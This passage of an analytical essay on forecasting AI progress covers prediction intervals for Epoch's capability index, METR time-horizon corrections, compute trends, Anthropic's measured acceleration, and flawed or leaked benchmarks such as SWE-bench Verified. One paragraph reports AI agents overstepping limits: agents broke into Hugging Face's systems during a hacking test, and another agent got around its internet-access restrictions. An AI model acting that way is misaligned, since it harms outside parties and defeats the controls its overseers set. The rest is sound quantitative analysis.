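The essay's claims about the horizons themselves are better supported. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.3 times the central estimate. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. Writing for METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

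### A range for the next model

A confidence interval for the line shows how precisely past models locate the average trend. Because new models scatter around that average, judging a single model requires a prediction interval, which includes the scatter. For a straight line fitted to n past models, the standard errors at date t are

for the line: s√(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

for one new model: s√(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

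Here s is the typical distance of past models from the line, t̄ is their average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their dates from t̄. With more data, every term shrinks except the 1 under the second square root, so a prediction interval never becomes narrower than the scatter of models around the line.

Epoch AI lists the reasoning models that set ECI records. A line fitted to the first six, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, rises by 14 points a year and predicts 152.6 for 7 October 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro that day, and it scored 150.3, which is 2.3 points below the prediction. A forecaster using the line's 90% confidence interval of ±2.0 would conclude that the model had fallen below the trend. However, GPT-5 Pro is within the 90% prediction interval of ±3.1. Without refitting, the same line missed the next six records by an average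 of 0.7 points, and by June 2026 its predictions were slightly too low.

This calculation treats the ECI scores as exact. Epoch's own interval allows for errors in the scores by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter each time. For 1 January 2027, Epoch's trend gives 170.0, with a 90% range from 166.2 to 176.4. That range spans more than eight months of progress. Even if the trend continues, about one record in ten should fall outside such an interval, and those are the records people will write about.

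In the same data, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, which is 3 points below the bottom of the interval for reasoning models on its release date, so ordinary scatter can't explain the gap. But it is 2 points above Epoch's separate line for non-reasoning models, which rises by only 6 points a year, and inside that line's interval of 130.3 to 140.4, though Epoch included GPT-4.5 when fitting the line.

Forecasters who build their own intervals will make them too wide if they add the 3.3 points of sampling error for GPQA Diamond to the scatter s, which already includes the sampling error in past scores. Intervals come out too narrow when the past models are not independent. Many of the more than 4,000 public leaderboard models analysed in *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) were modified copies of a few base models, so treating every copy as new evidence would overstate the precision of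 a fit.

Hardy and colleagues also measured how consistently raw scores rise with model size across benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of post-training. Their reliability measure is β²/(β² + V), where β is the average slope and V is the variance of the slopes between groups. For raw scores it was 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was about 94% of their average. For a general capability factor estimated from all the benchmarks, it was 0.97. This is a good reason to look for a shortfall in an index before a single test.

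### How the choice of dates changes the result

Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had gained about 15 ECI points a year since April 2024. The table applies that rate from 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 set the record at 150.0. The scores are from Epoch's study of how long each model stayed in the lead. They differ slightly from those in the previous example because Epoch periodically refits the index.

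| Date | New record | Gain since GPT-5 | Expected gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.9 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.3 | 10.6 | −0.7 |

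By October, the frontier had made only a fifth of the expected gain, a rate of about 3 points a year. The shortfall widened again in February but had closed by late April. Someone measuring from GPT-5 Pro in October would have found a rate of 20 points a year by April and could have reported an acceleration.

Short windows give extreme annual rates because the error in the scores stays about the same size however short the window is. An error of 2 points changes the annual rate by 12 points over the two months to October, but by less than 3 over the eight and a half months to April. Forecasters can guard against this by fixing the start and end dates before they see the scores, or by reporting the result for several windows. Searching the data for the date when the slope changed causes more false alarms.

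### Why a slowdown first appears as a wait

A chart of record scores shows only gains, because it leaves out any model that doesn't beat the previous record. If progress slows, the next point appears later, and until then the only new information is how long it has been since the last record.

Epoch counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. If new leaders arrived independently and at a constant rate, the chance of waiting longer than t for the next one would be e^(−t/m), where m is the average wait. With m at 1.65 months, a single gap chosen in advance has about a 5% chance of lasting longer than five months. The chance of at least one such gap among 17 is about 57%, so a long gap is much weaker evidence if the forecaster only picked it out after the fact.

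The assumption of independence is also wrong. Random arrivals with an average gap of seven weeks would have a median gap of about five weeks, but Epoch found a median of about seven. No lead since GPT-4's has lasted longer than o1's 98 days. The gaps have been more regular than chance would predict, perhaps because companies time their releases to respond to each other. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. This evidence suggests that the probability of a five-month gap is below 5%.

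Other kinds of dependence make long gaps more likely. A big jump raises the score the next model has to beat, and o1's long lead followed a jump of about 6 points. Rival companies also buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a single shortage could delay several of them at once.

Even the dates of the records are uncertain, because Epoch counts any increase as a new lead. In its study of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scores 161.0, so the lead did not change. In the September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 holds the record with 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Records also tend to go to models whose measured scores were inflated by chance, which makes the next model's gain look smaller than it was.

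To reduce these problems, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis on the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. That series can fall, so it shows a weak flagship immediately. Epoch also interpolated linearly between records and measured progress daily, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held under both changes. But interpolating across a gap requires the next record, so it can't help when that record hasn't arrived yet.

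### Errors that the intervals leave out

All these intervals are reliable only if the calculation is right. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regression that turns task results into time horizons. For each model, the regression should have found the horizon and slope that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

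A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. That is small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But the mistake shifted the horizons of all the strongest models in the same direction, so averaging over more of them would not have removed it. A forecaster who compared a new model's corrected horizon with its predecessor's uncorrected one could have found a shortfall that came entirely from the change in method.

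METR also tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, with effects that were often larger than the correction.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Different curve for success against task length | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Human task times capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
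| Adjustment for errors in human task times | 25–40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, with great uncertainty |

These effects overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Most of the alternatives fall within METR's published intervals, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

One of METR's experiments shows how a better model could get a shorter horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. If a new model's 50% horizon is shorter than expected, a forecaster should check its 80% horizon and its results on short tasks before concluding that the model has fallen behind.

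## Check whether the inputs grew as the trend assumes

A forecast of scores by date holds only while compute, data and training methods keep improving at their past pace. When a model falls below such a forecast by more than noise can explain, its developer may have used less compute, less data or weaker training methods than the trend assumes.

### How a slower input lowers a forecast by date

If capability is k ln F + b, as in the calculation for GPT-4.5, the yearly gain is k times the yearly growth in ln F, plus the yearly growth in b. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. With k at 0.168, that growth adds 0.27 capability units a year. Better methods add about 0.30, and the total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. The table repeats the calculation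 for slower growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in compute | Gain from compute | Gain from methods | Total | Error in the old forecast after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | – |
| Twofold | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

In every row, a tenfold increase in compute produces the same capability gain, so a forecaster who works from compute can keep the old relation and enter the smaller compute figure. A forecaster who works from dates will be nearly a year too optimistic after three years of twofold growth. The lower rows probably overstate progress, because companies find better methods by running experiments, which a chip shortage would also slow.

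To check compute, a forecaster estimates the size of training runs, such as those for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and compares their growth with the old rate. To check methods, the forecaster compares two models trained with similar compute and released about a year apart. The newer one should be ahead by about 0.3 units. To check data, the forecaster compares its growth with that of compute. Under the Chinchilla recipe, training tokens grow as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of training text should grow about 2.2-fold.

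### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. No previous GPT model had used less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch had no exact figures from OpenAI, so it relied on rough estimates and on what was worth paying for at the time.

Until reasoning training arrived in September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch estimates that the new techniques made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training budget. They also let developers match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, with $2 million spent on post-training in both cases, $200 million of pre-training with the old techniques performs no better than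 $20 million with the new ones. Epoch calls the tenfold reduction a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a cheaper model, but not why it didn't give GPT-4.5 the same training and get something better still. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. The new post-training needed many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model, and OpenAI would also have had to collect high-quality training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

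GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, so a forecaster who knew only that the training run had shrunk would have wrongly predicted a lower score. Epoch notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have taken them to about 56 times. With k at 0.168, the missing compute corresponds to about 0.49 units, or nearly eleven months of frontier progress, yet progress sped up from April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this was roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important, and mentions a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October of that year. Before making an allowance for slow growth in one input, the forecaster therefore also has to check that no other input made up for it.

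Epoch's figures count only the final training run. Although that run was smaller, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### The forecast for GPT-6, and what companies disclose

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could expand reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute several times. Epoch thought in September 2025 that this pace could not last much more than a year. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, and noted that OpenAI was adding large numbers of chips. It acknowledged that the prediction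 might be wrong if good training text, or the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs, ran short.

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 generation, under the name Astra, in September 2026. Judging Epoch's prediction requires an estimate of Astra's training compute, which OpenAI has not volunteered. According to *AI #196*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI did publish a record in November of how its pre-training perplexity had improved, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If OpenAI measured it on the same text throughout, the series can show whether pre-training is still improving at the old rate, but not how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better data or methods.

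In 2026, Anthropic let METR see how progress divided between compute, data and algorithms, but did not let it publish that breakdown. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists it among the material the company removed from METR's report.

Even if developers disclosed everything, a model's training compute would still be hard to define. Epoch AI points out that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that it isn't clear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

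### Smaller models and scarce data

A company may also choose a small model because it is cheaper and faster to run. Epoch considered this as a reason for GPT-5's modest size but was unsure how much it mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a small model to imitate it. A new small model will often look weak beside an old large one, and the gap then reflects a commercial decision. Comparing models of the same class avoids this problem. Anthropic sells Claude models in several sizes, and in 2026 it added Mythos, a class above Opus, its previous largest. A chart that runs from Opus to Mythos therefore combines progress over time with an increase in size.

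A forecaster who extrapolates from compute should count a lasting data shortage as a break in the trend, whereas a smaller training run leaves the trend intact. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data. If the supply of useful text stops growing, D is fixed, and a developer can spend extra compute only on a larger model or on repeating text. Enlarging the model shrinks A/N^α but not B/D^β, so the loss levels off at E + B/D^β instead of E. The formula still holds, but the simple line relating capability to compute does not, because it depended on model size and data growing together.

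The most recent evidence is against such a shortage, at least at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no sign that limits on data, algorithms, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. The finding is still better evidence than outsiders had in 2025, and it makes a data shortage a poor default explanation for a weak model from a company like Anthropic.

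### Pauses and unreleased models

Several companies slowed or withheld work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a narrower pause, in which the company stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced another pause in training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model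 did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A pause in training delays the capability itself, while withholding a finished model delays only the public's knowledge of it. If every model comes out three months after it is finished, the public record trails private progress by three months but rises at the same rate. The public record rises more slowly only while the delay is growing. If the delay grows from one month to three over a year, that year's releases cover only ten months of progress. At 14 ECI points a year, the public record would then rise by 11.7 points, which is 2.3 below the trend.

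By the same arithmetic, a complete two-week halt lowers the expected score by about half a point. The 90% prediction interval for a new record extended about 3 points either side of the trend line, so a halt would have to last more than eleven weeks to move a model out of that range by itself. The pauses of summer 2026 were shorter than that or covered only part of the work.

They had no visible effect on the public record up to September. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. Epoch's forecast of 170.0 for January 2027 implies a trend value of about 165.4 for early September, so Astra was slightly ahead of the trend despite the August pause. The autumn is harder to judge. thezvi reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, at most twelve weeks after the first public version. That is shorter than the 98 days for which o1 held the record. Astra 6.2's ECI score will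 be a better guide than the time between releases.

METR's report on Anthropic gives a rare look at the size of the gap between public and private models. It includes three recent unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the company finished training one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October, so some of the public models' lag is just the usual interval between training and release. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the company's recent pace.

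Leaving out unreleased models can still change a conclusion. In its documentation for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later put the figure at 1.9 and, according to Infobae, attributed the difference to the new unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone with only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress before or after it.

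### Why Anthropic's progress sped up

The same checks apply when a model gains more than the trend predicts, because an unusual increase in one input can look like a lasting change in the trend. METR's study is the most detailed attempt to separate the two. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had internal benchmark scores, training compute figures and records of algorithmic efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

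METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Steady growth in training compute still contributes to progress, but it can't explain why progress sped up, so the other inputs must account for the entire increase. Suppose Anthropic started with the industry-wide split from Ho and colleagues, in which compute supplied 0.25 of the yearly 0.55 units and methods supplied 0.30. Raising the total by a factor of 1.9 gives about 1.05. If compute still supplies 0.25, methods must supply 0.80, more than two and a half times their old rate.

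METR's guess, which does not come from a regression, is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considers those answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster individual does not make a whole company faster by the same factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier judged that help from AI was probably too small to explain the jump at Mythos. He cited an internal survey in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level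 research scientist.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and confirm that its findings depended on the missing evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify. The public can therefore see the measured acceleration and its error range, but mostly has to trust the account of what caused it.

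### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but gives less of the credit to AI. He draws attention to the compute that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to final training runs. If AI lets researchers produce and code more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

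software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Suppose software progress has to run 2.65 times as fast as before, the figure implied by the industry-wide split. If R&D compute stayed on its old path, research labour would have to rise to about 5.9 times its old path. If R&D compute rose in step with labour, 2.65 times as much of each would be enough. Labour would then account for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and if a fifth of the extra labour came from hiring, AI's share would be 44%. That is only an illustration, but Tadepalli also puts the share below 50%, and he says the result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

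His argument doesn't contradict METR's finding on compute, because METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI prompted the purchase, even though the compute produced part of the acceleration. For a forecast, it matters more that R&D compute costs money and needs chips. An acceleration that depends on it will fade if the company can't keep expanding its budget, even if its AI models keep improving.

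*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises an analysis of AI research spending by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They agree that AI progress has accelerated but find diminishing returns to research spending, so each unit of progress costs more than the last. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company that spends 1.8 times as much and progresses 1.5 times as fast pays 20% more for each unit of progress. Garicano and Imas also estimate an economic model of AI improving itself and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

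METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, and asked staff and examined internal data to find out why, while Garicano and Imas compared that pace with its cost. Both can be right, but rising costs favour a forecast in which the faster pace lasts only as long as spending keeps growing quickly, while METR's reading is more compatible with the pace increasing on its own.

The attribution also matters for applying Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli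 is right, it is harder to judge whether AI caused the acceleration than whether progress was fast enough.

### A slow starting point

A ratio of 1.9 between the new and old rates could partly reflect a slow old rate, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing a recent AECI trend of about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025. If a normal rate for a company in Anthropic's position was 19 points a year, the recent rate would be only about 1.5 times normal.

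Mythos complicates the comparison further, because a larger class of model can raise scores once without speeding up later progress. dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos and found that it fitted the data quite well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, Anthropic has still sped up, but part of the apparent change in slope is a one-off gain that forecasters shouldn't extend into future years.

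Epoch's public index gives some support for a slow start. If the industry's frontier had begun rising 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, it would have been about 8 ECI points above the old trend line by June 2026, but it was only slightly above. Models from OpenAI and Google held the record for most of that period, and Anthropic took it in June. This roughly fits the idea that Anthropic had been catching up, although the AECI may weigh different skills and Epoch can't score models that Anthropic hasn't released.

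## Check whether the benchmark can still register progress

A model's score can fall below the trend even when compute, data and methods advanced as the trend assumes and the model improved as expected. Models may already have solved nearly every question in the benchmark, or faulty questions and tests may cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Older models may have seen the answers during training, which makes their scores too high and the next gain too small. If people grade the answers, their standards may rise as AI gets better.

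### The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a real bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 from a larger one, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

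According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In a comment on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley put the best score at about 64% in April 2025. The best score therefore rose about 11 points in about four months, then only 6 points in the next six months.

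To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single mathematical bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining seven had various faults.

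Three experts had reviewed each of these problems in 2024 and accepted it. The faults became easier to find once a strong model kept failing the same problems, so a forecaster who suspects that a benchmark is flawed should first check the questions that the best models get wrong.

### Correcting the scores for a ceiling

If no model can pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Dividing a published score by 0.836 then gives the share of sound problems the model solved.

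The gain then needs a scale that allows for the S-shaped curve. In the ECI formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), which rearranges to

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. On a single benchmark, a gain in log-odds is therefore proportional to the gain in capability.

| | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 74.9% | 80.9% | 0.35 |
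| Corrected for a ceiling of 83.6% | 89.6% | 96.8% | 1.25 |

The correction more than triples the gain and removes most of the slowdown. In the published scores, the monthly gain in log-odds fell from 0.13 between April and August 2025 to 0.06 in the following six months. With the correction, it fell only from 0.24 to 0.21.

Correcting for the ceiling also makes one well-known forecast's miss look smaller. Staley pointed out that *AI 2027* had expected a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was 75%. A score of 85% is above the implied ceiling, so if the ceiling is hard, no model could have reached it. The forecast rise from 64% to 85% is a gain of 1.16 in log-odds. The published scores show a gain of 0.52, a shortfall of 0.64. When both published scores are corrected for the ceiling, the gain is 0.98 and the shortfall is 0.18.

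But the correction leaves only 13 or 14 sound problems that the best model hadn't solved, so misjudging a few faults makes a big difference to the result. With a ceiling of 86%, the gain in the table would be 0.85, and with a ceiling of 82% it would be 1.94. OpenAI's audit was also likely to miss faults that would make the published scores too high. The engineers chose problems that o3 tended to fail, so they could find tests that reject correct fixes but had little chance of finding tests that accept wrong ones.

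More generally, *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius do for temperature. Log-odds, for example, are proportional to capability only if the ECI formula describes the benchmark well, and a few problems at the top of the range that models keep failing can easily spoil the fit. The corrected gain of 1.25 is therefore good evidence that the published scores could have hidden a lot of progress, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

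### Leaked answers and a softer ceiling

Dividing by 0.836 assumes that no model ever passes a faulty problem, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which apparently came from public release notes.

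OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what that model had memorized. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. The three models tested, versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all reproduced parts of problems or fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the fix, including line numbers.

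These probes show that the models had seen some of the problems in training. They don't show how many points the leaks added, which is what a forecaster needs. A rough calculation can at least show how much the leaks might matter. If the 31 problems are all among the 82 faulty ones, and the model with the top score of 80.9% also solved 31 of the faulty problems, then it solved about 374 of the 418 sound problems, or 89%. Its gain over the earlier model on the sound problems depends on how many faulty problems the earlier model solved.

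| Faulty problems solved by the earlier model | Faulty problems solved by the later model | Sound problems solved, earlier and later | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6%, 96.8% | 1.25 |
| 31 | 31 | 82.2%, 89.4% | 0.60 |
| 15 | 31 | 86.0%, 89.4% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 31 | 89.6%, 89.4% | −0.03 |

In the bottom row, the later model did no better on sound problems, and its whole improvement came from passing tests that a fair solver would fail. The same published scores could result from rapid progress or from no progress at all.

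Later scores can also test whether 84% is a hard ceiling. A model that scores 90% must have passed at least 32 of the faulty problems, and one that scores 95% at least 57. Scores that high would rule out a hard ceiling, but they wouldn't show whether the models had remembered the answers or had become good at guessing what a badly written test checks for.

The 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved already suggest that the ceiling is soft, and the edit_only case and the probes make leaks the most likely reason. A forecaster should therefore treat 1.25 as the gain under an assumption that is probably false. Although the faulty tests hid some progress, leaks probably account for some of the visible progress.

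Other benchmarks are a better guide to whether coding models had slowed down or the benchmark had stopped working. The ECI record was only slightly behind its trend in early February 2026 and had caught up by late April. A real break in the trend therefore probably doesn't explain the SWE-bench slowdown, though a general index could miss a slowdown confined to coding. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

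### How a leak makes the next model look worse

For a forecaster measuring gains, a leak that raised the old model's score matters as much as one that raised the new model's, though complaints about leaks are usually about the new model. In an invented example, an old model can solve 60% of questions without leaked answers and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test, so it scores 68%. The new model can solve 70% without leaked answers, and it scores 70% because its developer removed them from its training data. The benchmark shows a gain of 2 points, when the real gain is 10.

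If both models had memorised the same fifth of the questions, they would score 68% and 76%, and the 8-point gain would still be 2 points too small. A leak exaggerates progress only if it raises the new model's score more than the old one's.

To check for this, a tester can give both models new questions of similar difficulty that neither could have seen. If the old model's score drops much further than the new one's, a leak had inflated the old score. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, because a harder set will lower both scores even without a leak. Probes like OpenAI's are easier to run and can show which benchmarks to distrust. When OpenAI used them on SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it recommends, it found a few leaks there too, but they were rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete fix.

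### FrontierMath's corrected problems

A benchmark with a low maximum achievable score can still register most progress while models score far below that maximum. Epoch AI's FrontierMath had more faults than SWE-bench Verified, but they affected early measurements of progress less. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest level, from 50 problems to 43.

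In the worst case, where every error made a correct answer count as wrong, the ceiling would have been 58%. Even then, a model that went from 5% to 10% would have gained 0.75 in log-odds on the published scores and 0.79 after correcting for that ceiling. The best models scored about 5% on Tier 4 when it launched in July 2025, so these errors would not have explained an early shortfall there.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 42 of the 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site. Had the errors remained, the 58% ceiling would have made the model appear to stall at little more than half marks.

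A chart that runs from 5% to 97.6% also combines scores from two versions of the problem set. The change of version can't explain a rise that large, but it could easily distort a comparison between two models released a few months apart, one before the change and one after. To separate the effect of the correction from that of better models, Epoch or anyone else with the models' answers would need to score the same answers under both versions and report the difference.

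Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. The corrected version fixed the faults, but a future model can solve at most one more problem than Astra did.

### When METR ran out of long tasks

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but measuring one requires tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR places a model's time horizon between easy tasks it can do and hard ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

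METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its newly expanded set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, "nearly saturated". In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that it couldn't measure reliably beyond that length. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that horizons on this kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that METR's evaluators could write long enough tasks to keep up. Going from 16 hours to 100 takes 2.6 doublings. If the guess was right, a chart that stopped at 16 hours would have missed more than ten months of progress.

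In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the claim that Mythos had broken the chart. He pointed out that METR's tasks left plenty of room to measure progress if a model had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. This check is useful because requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter, and METR has more tasks of that length. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, for example, was only a little over an hour. But the 80% horizon depends heavily on occasional failures at short tasks, so it measures reliability more than the ability to do long projects. A forecaster who needs to know about long projects still needs longer tasks.

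Adding longer tasks brings back the problem of joining two versions of a test. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that this change greatly raised METR's estimate of the recent rate of progress. On the revised set of tasks, the horizons of models released since 2024 had doubled every 89 days. METR's earlier estimate, for the whole period since 2019, was a doubling every seven months.

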